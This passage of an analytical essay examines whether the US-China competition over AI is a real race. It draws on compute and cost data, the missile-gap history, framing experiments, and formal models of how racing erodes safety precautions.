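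For a runaway lead, it matters how much of the speed-up comes from AI, because only that part feeds on itself. METR guessed about 80 percent, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that a company whose researchers can test more ideas will also want more chips to test them on. Tadepalli uses a model in which

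software progress ∝ (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

To double progress through labor alone, AI would have to multiply labor by 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. If the company also had 1.5 times the research compute it would otherwise have had, a 2.5-fold increase in labor would be enough. The 1.5 is an illustration, but on Tadepalli's own estimate, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If so, the feedback loop is weaker, but the contest is no more even, because extra research compute favors whoever has the most chips.

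In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used similar arithmetic to reach a more alarming conclusion. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) If training compute grows at its old rate, doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. It has to rise further as researchers use up the easy ideas, so Cotra guesses about 10 times. In an internal emoji poll, Anthropic employees put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence. If better AI keeps multiplying labor like this, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

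That extrapolation may fail well before then. Ten quick experiments can still yield nothing useful, and each may have to wait for a training run. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes a July 2026 report in which the group argues that even millions of automated researchers could get stuck dividing up their work and combining the results. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of its bottlenecks.

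### Does the leader pull away?

METR compared Anthropic only with its own past, so the estimate can't show whether Anthropic is pulling away from other developers. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. That could suggest a widening gap, but METR says Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

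Measuring a lead in months can also hide a change in its size. Suppose a follower matches the leader's models six months later. At first, the gap equals six months of progress. If both start advancing twice as fast and the delay stays at six months, the gap grows to a year of progress at the original pace. If they advance ten times as fast, it grows to five years of progress at that pace. The gap stays the same size only if the follower also catches up faster, perhaps by using AI.

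Estimates of how far China currently trails in AI are rough. Anthropic estimated "at least several months". Open-weight models offer another way to estimate the gap, because the best of them are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Larger open models, which need a data center, should trail by less.

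The gap may be wider, though, between the unreleased models that researchers use at work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public releases could still be read as a single jump followed by progress at the usual rate. Only the unreleased models make the acceleration clear. A foreign government that judges by product launches could therefore underestimate how far ahead an American company is.

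The American advantage in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a November 2026 comparison of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger, one of China's largest, has 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 by early 2028.

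Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It also gets less computing out of each gigabyte of that memory. Epoch AI forecasts that the shortage will ease while the gap in chip performance grows. Multiplying the two gaps gives a rough idea of how much more computing power Nvidia's chips supply in total:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
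| Usable high-bandwidth memory | 73× | 11× |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | nearly 3× | 9× |
| Implied total compute | about 200× | about 100× |

These gaps are only in production. Chinese companies also use foreign chips, and American export policy affects how many they can buy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

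China is far behind in chips but apparently only months behind in released models, most likely because matching an existing model takes far fewer resources than being the first to build one.

### Copying and falling costs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and a co-author that extra data and compute bring diminishing returns. Advancing the frontier then takes more effort than catching up to it, and a follower can also use the leader's work. One method is distillation, in which the follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This can reproduce much of an expensive model's behavior without repeating all the research behind it. The follower can do this as an ordinary paying customer, without breaking into the leader's systems.

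A more direct option for states is to steal the model's weights, which would give them most of the leader's achievement at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a security scale from 1 to 5, where a company at level 5 can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025, they reported that AI companies were generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and that a few months of quick fixes were very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5.

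Both methods have limits. Distillation copies only what the leader lets customers use, so a company can protect its best model by keeping it in-house, though it then gives up the revenue from selling it. A stolen model still needs chips to run on. If the leader has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies. If those copies are doing AI research, the thief may soon fall behind again.

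Falling costs help followers even if nobody steals anything. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3. Under 18 months later, the same score cost 0.04 cents per question with GPT-5.6 Luna.

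At that rate, a country with 7 percent of its rival's compute could, after about a year, run today's best capability as widely as its rival runs it now. A capability that is dangerous even at small scale, such as help with designing a pathogen, would spread this way even if the leader stayed ahead. But the leader can use the same savings to run better models, so falling costs spread older capabilities without necessarily closing the gap. These savings also apply only to running models, and training a new frontier model may not get cheaper at all.

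Even the 13-fold figure depends on what one counts. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index from 3,208 models and 86 providers. Adjusted for quality, posted prices roughly halved in a year, a far slower fall. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models work through problems at greater length and providers charge for every step. A hospital that uses AI to complete tasks may therefore see little of the saving shown on a benchmark chart.

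### From a better model to a stronger country

Even a wide and lasting lead in models doesn't make a country powerful until people use the models. Ding's objection to Anthropic, that armies and businesses are slow to adopt general-purpose technologies, is part of his larger theory about why some great powers overtake others. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the winner is the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, which takes a great many ordinary engineers. He rejects the common view that the winner is the country that dominates the newest industry.

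Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but Ding argues that the United States gained more from that period because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and used machine tools in many industries. In the 1980s, Japanese companies overtook American ones in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to become the leading economy. It didn't, and Ding argues that this was because the United States used computers across more of its economy.

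If AI follows the same pattern, a country with slightly worse models could end up stronger because its factories, hospitals and offices use them better. The theory doesn't predict that China will be that country, since Ding finds that China is slow to adopt new technology. The theory is based on a few industrial revolutions that unfolded over decades. But a government can benefit from one narrow military capability, such as a system that breaks into an enemy's networks, without transforming its economy, and it may need that capability for only a few weeks.

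World domination would take much more than that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on work by Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mostly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been too slow for AI to mass-produce them soon. A nuclear-armed rival could still retaliate unless the leading country could disable nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once.

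Ding's evidence would count for less if AI could manage its own adoption. METR's estimate doesn't show how soon that might happen, because it covers tasks that, unlike reorganizing a navy, have clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. If AI learns to write its own software in one year but needs ten to change how an army fights, rivals have most of a decade to respond.

### The case against a decisive advantage, and the reply

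People who expect a single winner often imagine that the first country to cross some threshold will dominate all the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest thinking of AI progress as a long staircase. A country on step 30 might dominate one on step 15, but not necessarily one on step 29. Diminishing returns, distillation and theft all make it harder to get 15 steps ahead. A rival that sees the gap growing can also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers before the leader can stop it.

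Cotra's idea of compounding acceleration is the best reply to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, though Cotra was not writing about them. Progress in many steps protects a follower only if the leader takes them slowly. If progress speeds up tenfold, a six-month delay covers as many steps as five years used to, and the rival has only months to notice, steal a model or agree on an attack. The leader could also use its AI to strengthen its security, making theft harder just when the rival most needed it.

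Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum anticipate the objection. They argue that an explosion in capabilities would make loss of control more likely, and that a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone. This is a good reason not to want to win that way, though a weaker reason to think that nobody could. The risk of losing control lowers the chance that a fast leader ends up dominant but doesn't eliminate it, and officials who trust their engineers may accept that risk.

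Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how their arguments change the game by revising a payoff table. These are A's payoffs, and B's mirror them:

| | As advocates of racing see it | After adding the dangers of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the ranking of the numbers is meant to matter. In the "advocates" column, racing is A's best response whatever B does. In the last column, A gains nothing by racing if B holds back, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

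That conclusion is fragile. Suppose A thinks B will race with probability p. Racing is then worth 3(1 − p) + p = 3 − 2p to A, and holding back is worth 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p, so racing is better for any p above zero. If racing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 3, A would do better to hold back as long as p was below one third. For A to hold back despite some doubt about B, racing alone must be worth less to A than mutual restraint, not just the same.

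Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's wider case does not depend on holding p fixed. They argue that no country is certain to race, and that if one starts racing, its rival becomes more likely to do the same, so A's choice changes p as well as A's payoff. They leave open what A should do if it knows that B will race regardless.

### Why a dominant company is not a dominant state

AI companies can also win in a more ordinary way, by taking most of the market. Scale helps, because training a model costs about the same however many people use it. A model that costs $1 billion to train costs $10 per customer with 100 million customers and $100 with 10 million. Access to capital helps too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for compute, compute produces better models and better models bring in more revenue. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's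 computing bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and few newcomers could raise $10 billion.

Customer lock-in looks weaker so far. A bank that has built its software around one model will hesitate to switch, but being early did not protect OpenAI, as Todd finds that OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year while Anthropic's was growing tenfold. A technical lead doesn't protect prices for long. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls fastest at first, by 66 percent a quarter. They suggest that companies can charge a premium only briefly before competition and better technology remove it.

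Tabarrok (2026) thinks, in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, that cheap open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies are quickly making their own models cheaper at any given level of performance. That may well keep a handful of rich companies on top, but it is much weaker evidence that one of them will have the market to itself.

Even if one company had a monopoly on AI, its home country would not be in charge of the world. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Their governments have gained wealth and some bargaining power, but the Netherlands does not dictate terms to its neighbors, and Taiwan still fears invasion. A company also depends on its government. It needs the courts to enforce its contracts, and it needs permission to build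 power plants or export products. The government can tax the company, break it up or cut it off from foreign customers.

The same dependence limits what a government gains from a national champion. Foreign customers may switch suppliers if they fear a cutoff, and a company that sells its best model everywhere helps foreign economies as well as its home economy. The exception would be a company whose AI gave it the means to defy its government, though officials who expected this would have strong reason to take control of the company first.

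## Who gains from describing AI as a race

A national champion gains a great deal if officials think it could give its home country control of the world, even though it may never do so. In January 2025, the day after attending Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War." Wang then led Scale AI, which had received a $249 million deal from the Department of Defense in 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He may have been sincere. Commercial motives help explain why people keep describing AI as a race, but they don't show whether the description is true.

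### What each group gets from the story

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of a race brings American AI companies government support and protects them from regulation, because calls for accountability look like attacks on the national interest. Such talk may also make the companies seem too strategically important for the government to let them fail. Opponents of regulation used the race argument against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust bills in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability.

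The story can support almost any request. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. Companies with different products draw different conclusions from the same premise:

| Company | What winning requires | What the company would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | The world builds its AI on American chips | More customers abroad |
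| Anthropic | China cannot get the best chips | Weaker competitors |
| OpenAI | American models stay ahead | Faster data center construction, government customers, freer use of copyrighted material |
| Palantir | The American military has the best AI | Defense contracts |

Someone who agrees that the United States must win the AI race still has to decide whether to sell chips to China, and American administrations have decided differently. The Biden administration restricted sales in 2022. David Sacks, as Trump's AI czar, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to build its own. Nvidia and Oracle objected to export controls, so describing AI as a race can lead to policies that companies oppose.

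Security agencies gain a reason to ask for more money. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States. Some of the growth would probably have happened anyway, because AI was also becoming more useful to armies.

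Describing AI as a race gives politicians a simple rival and a way to win over colleagues who would otherwise ignore a technical bill. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer. This does not always work. In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The law professor Gilad Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the House passed the ban, but it never became law.

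Investors can justify years of losses if they expect the winner to take the whole market. Suppose five companies each need $50 billion before they make a profit. If one of them will win a monopoly worth $500 billion, and all have an equal chance, each company is worth $100 billion on average and is a good investment. If the five will instead split a $150 billion market equally, each is worth only $30 billion, less than the investment it needs. Investors who expect the government to rescue a strategically important company have even less to lose.

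Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. He then started a hedge fund, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He profits if people take his advice, but someone who sincerely believed the forecast would also have invested based on it.

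### How the story spread

American fears of losing an AI race date mostly from 2017. In July, China's State Council published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world." People still quote that line, usually without his remark that a monopoly would be undesirable. According to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials that same year of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch."

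In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh gave an early warning that either talk of an AI race or an actual race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and states were announcing ambitious goals. But they wanted AI development to be described in a way that would encourage collaboration.

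Companies soon used the race story to argue against regulation. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. Rendall and colleagues note that in August 2026 he called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals."

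The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the US government focused in 2021 and 2022 on preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI, then narrowed its focus to what China might do if it reached AGI first. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Biden officials increasingly believed that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first.

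Commercial motives cannot explain all of this. Two of the research organizations that shaped the Biden administration's thinking, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. People who fear superintelligence have their own reasons to emphasize how powerful it would be. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* complained that such talk makes nations compete, encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. (Transformer discloses that the same foundation is its main funder. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper behind its article, so the 2018 warning and this later history are not independent.)

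The lobbying has since become more expensive. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website to tell Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though his main stated objection was that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race. That August, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that might help China get ahead.

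### The Chinese version

Chinese officials and executives have incentives too, but researchers have documented them much less thoroughly. Lawfare describes AI in China as a state-led initiative that is part of Beijing's plans for self-reliance, industrial upgrading and national security. A company or ministry that wants money may therefore do better by promising self-reliance than victory over the United States. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning body, compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. That comparison suits a planning agency because it gives the agency a role in every industry.

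Chinese chipmakers probably gain the most from the rivalry. Huawei would struggle to sell AI chips against Nvidia in an open market, but American export controls remove much of that competition. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that the Biden-era controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Chinese companies that build models have more mixed interests, because they benefit from state support but also want Nvidia's chips.

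The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, but their companies have much less money to spend on it than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government's most detailed AI strategy, the AI+ plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and in the five-year plan of March 2026 the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. A secret project would not appear in either document, but it would need an enormous number of chips in one place, and Transformer finds no concerted move by Beijing to centralize them.

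### How talk could start a race

Talk matters most when a government uses it to guess what a rival will do. In the earlier payoff table, once racing alone is worth only 2.5, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than one third likely to race. Suppose Beijing puts that chance at 20 percent, and then American officials announce a race. Beijing thinks they would do so 90 percent of the time if they were really racing to superintelligence, and 40 percent of the time if they only wanted lighter rules for their companies. Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, raises its estimate to:

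(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.36

That is just over a third, so Beijing starts racing. Washington sees the new Chinese data centers, makes a similar calculation and decides that it was right all along, although it was wrong when its officials made the announcement and became right only once Beijing started racing.

If Beijing instead thinks that American officials would announce a race whatever they were doing, it learns nothing from the announcement and its estimate stays at 20 percent. So the rhetoric is most dangerous when listeners can't tell whether officials are describing a real plan or just trying to win support.

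There are hints of this mechanism in practice. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told one meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. The cycle of American export controls and Chinese responses, which Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls a "snowball effect," is weaker evidence, because China would have responded to losing access to chips even if nobody had mentioned a race. China also hasn't begun an obvious sprint to superintelligence after nearly a decade of American talk about a race, so Beijing may discount much of what it hears.

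### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads across the world in about half an hour. They had some reason to. In October 1957 the Soviets used such a rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In November 1957 the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Dwight Eisenhower, urged a build-up.

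The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) tells what happened next, drawing on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND. According to Ellsberg, American intelligence concluded in 1961 that the Soviets had exactly four ICBMs, all at one site. The United States had about forty. (The declassified estimate gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, which is still well below the American number.)

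Many of the people involved benefited from the mistaken belief in a missile gap. The Air Force, which made the highest estimates of Soviet strength, would operate the new American ICBMs. John F. Kennedy used the supposed gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election. Khrushchev gained prestige from missiles the Soviet Union had not built. The Army and Navy doubted the estimates, but they were competing with the Air Force for money, so they had an interest as well. Officials sidelined their dissent and kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years.

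The rapid American build-up hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and around 1970 the Soviet Union overtook it in the number of ICBMs. How much the American build-up caused the Soviet one is still disputed. The missile gap is therefore a clear example of a false belief driving a build-up, but it is less clear that the build-up then made the belief true.

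A similar belief about AI is common today. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12 percent thought the United States was. American officials mostly know better, and Trump says the United States is leading. Officials are more likely to be wrong about whether China is pursuing the same goal than about which country is ahead.

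Satellite photographs helped settle the argument about Soviet missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can easily count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Missy Cummings, an AI expert whose work the Bulletin cites, warns that advances in AI are also relatively easy to fake. A government that wanted to look stronger than it was could boast as Khrushchev did, and its rivals might waste a great deal of money trying to match it.

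### Experiments on framing

There is little direct evidence that race language changes people's views on AI policy. The closest test is a 2018 survey experiment by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reported in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University. They randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to four groups and registered their analysis in advance (GovAI, *Appendix A*).

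All participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The control group read nothing more. A second group read a short article arguing that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. A third group read a warning that the race could lead to catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk. A fourth read the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. All four groups then rated two policies: investing more in military AI, and working hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

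The messages changed opinions little, and only the warning with Musk's quotation had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent, though that figure is hard to translate into a number of people changing their minds. Many respondents treated cooperation and more military investment as compatible. The correlation between support for the two was close to zero (−0.05), and 29 percent of those who favored cooperation also favored more military investment. Every respondent had already read about an arms race, which may be why the nationalist article did not make people noticeably more hawkish. It also means the experiment can compare arguments about a race but cannot show what people would think if nobody had mentioned one. The experiment did not cover the speed of AI development or domestic safety rules.

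Laboratory games give better evidence that a label can matter. In a 2004 study, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had people play a prisoner's dilemma, calling it the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others. The payoffs were identical, but about a third of players cooperated in the first version and about two thirds in the second. A 2012 study by Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when players took turns and the second knew what the first had done. The label apparently changed what players expected of each other, as in the calculation about Beijing. But governments have spies, satellites and long experience of their rivals, so a label should influence them less than it influences strangers in a laboratory.

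Polls suggest that many Americans do not see winning the AI race as an overriding goal. Pew found that 43 percent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI (54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats). Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that a majority of voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar result, but a coalition of artists and writers who want protection from AI had commissioned that poll, so the industry is not the only group that pays for evidence that helps its case.

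*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to showing how people weigh these goals. It surveyed people in seven countries about policies whose features the researchers varied, and respondents in every country preferred safety to innovation. But it did not test whether hearing about a race would change that preference.

### Rivalry under any name

The United States and China would compete over AI even if no one called it a race. Advanced chips are scarce, both armed forces want better weapons, and China's 2017 AI plan gave American officials something real to respond to. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, argues that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for these two countries because so much depends on having the best models, the most compute and the most talent. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* focuses more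 on exports, arguing that China's cheap technology is winning customers abroad and could help spread an authoritarian model of government.

Outselling the United States in AI would not let China dominate it. But a government can have good reason to compete without expecting world domination, such as not wanting its army to depend on a rival's software.

Racing on incomplete information can also be reasonable. The scientists who pushed for an American atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. They could not have known that Hitler decided against an all-out effort to build one in June 1942, and the Bulletin accepts that they were "surely right" to go ahead that year. It is harder to defend continuing the Manhattan Project after late 1944, when Allied investigators learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on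 grounds of conscience.

Earlier false alarms about missiles don't show that later alarms were false. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviets had actually built, and found that the forecasts had usually been too low. Arms manufacturers stood to profit from alarm in both 1958 and 1965, so a skeptic who looked only at their motives would have been right to dismiss the alarm in 1958 but wrong to dismiss it in 1965.

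## How racing reduces safety: the main models

Developers who believe they are in a race have a reason to take fewer precautions, even if they are wrong about the race and would all like AI to be safe. Economists and philosophers have built small mathematical models to work out how much caution such developers would give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented an early model that later modelers still cite.

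### Enmity and the size of the lead

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c that it can't change, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution lowers its score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

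A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Enmity, e, measures how zero-sum an attitude is, much as r did for relative gains. It also measures the winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to finish first than second if there is no catastrophe. So e can be high without any hostility, as it is for a company that would go bankrupt if it came second, or a government that expects the winner to dominate it.

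Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can stay behind and get (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI succeeds with probability s. Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − D, which is then also its payoff. It prefers to overtake if

s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e

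So the leader can keep its safety at D/e, or at 1 if D/e is larger than 1. If it took any more care, the follower would cut its own safety and win. The chance of disaster is 1 − D/e.

Take D = 0.2, a lead that the follower could wipe out by giving up a fifth of full safety:

| Enmity | Highest safety the leader can keep | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| e = 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
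| e = 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

The rows differ only in how much each team minds losing. The technology and the teams' abilities are the same in every row, and the leader always wins.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also derives the follower's safety level, which is (1 − e) times the leader's. This makes their two scores equal, so the leader would lose if it added even a small precaution. At e = 1, the follower takes no precautions.

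The formula gives some support to Amodei's argument that a comfortable lead leaves room for safety. At e = 1, raising D from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 50 percent. But a government that widens its lead by cutting off its rival's chips may also make both sides more afraid of losing. If D rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while e rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of disaster stays at 60 percent.

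Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory (the "Better dead than Red" attitude). Rendall and colleagues think similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

### More teams and more information

A lead of 0.2 is only one possibility. To average over all of them, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

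| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in each row, because there are more rivals to beat and the top two are likely to be closer together. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high enough. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

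More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability will cut corners if it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. If all capabilities are public, the winner will be reckless whenever it has one close rival, which happens more often. Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and μ are low, but the race is always at least as safe when teams don't know any capabilities, including their own.

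This result depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues study a race between two states in which a higher score only improves the odds of winning. They call the size of this effect decisiveness. Suppose two equally capable states both start at full safety, with e = 0.9, and one of them cuts its safety by 0.2. If decisiveness is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent, but its expected payoff falls from 0.55 to 0.48. If decisiveness is 10, its chance rises to 88 percent and its expected payoff to 0.72. So states have little reason to cut safety when the race is uncertain.

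When the model includes luck, public information is usually safer than private information, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6.

They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending far more on speed. The case fits the theory, but the United States had entered the war by then, which would also have raised enmity.

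Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for instance by running dangerous tests. Each state's own care then protects it less, since its rival may be careless, so it takes less care. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's and e = 0.9, states that don't know their capabilities choose only 55 percent of the safety they would otherwise choose.

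In Armstrong's model, a tie (D = 0) is the worst position, because any enmity then drives safety to zero. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states wait until they understand a technology better, and reaches a different conclusion. If enmity is high and the laggard is only a little behind, it gambles on an unsafe version because it can't expect to win otherwise, and the danger falls if it catches up. The laggard doesn't gamble if enmity is moderate or it is far behind, and in those cases catching up raises the danger. So between bitter rivals, a small lead might be worse than none, which would be a problem for a strategy that depends on being several months ahead.

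### Gan's model of racing companies

These models describe a race as a single choice or a series of gambles. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how many months competition would save, and at what risk. In the model, three AI companies race through what Gan calls the takeoff, the period from when AI can do the work of machine learning engineers to when it surpasses the best human experts in every field.

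Each of the three companies divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on making its AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the company chooses how much to give capability research. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake. Otherwise, one of them wins a prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a company's odds against that rival by 2.5.

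Slowing down gives safety researchers more time to learn before AI reaches each new level of capability, but it also means living longer with systems that are already dangerous. In Gan's baseline case the learning matters more, so delay reduces the total hazard, which is roughly the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe.

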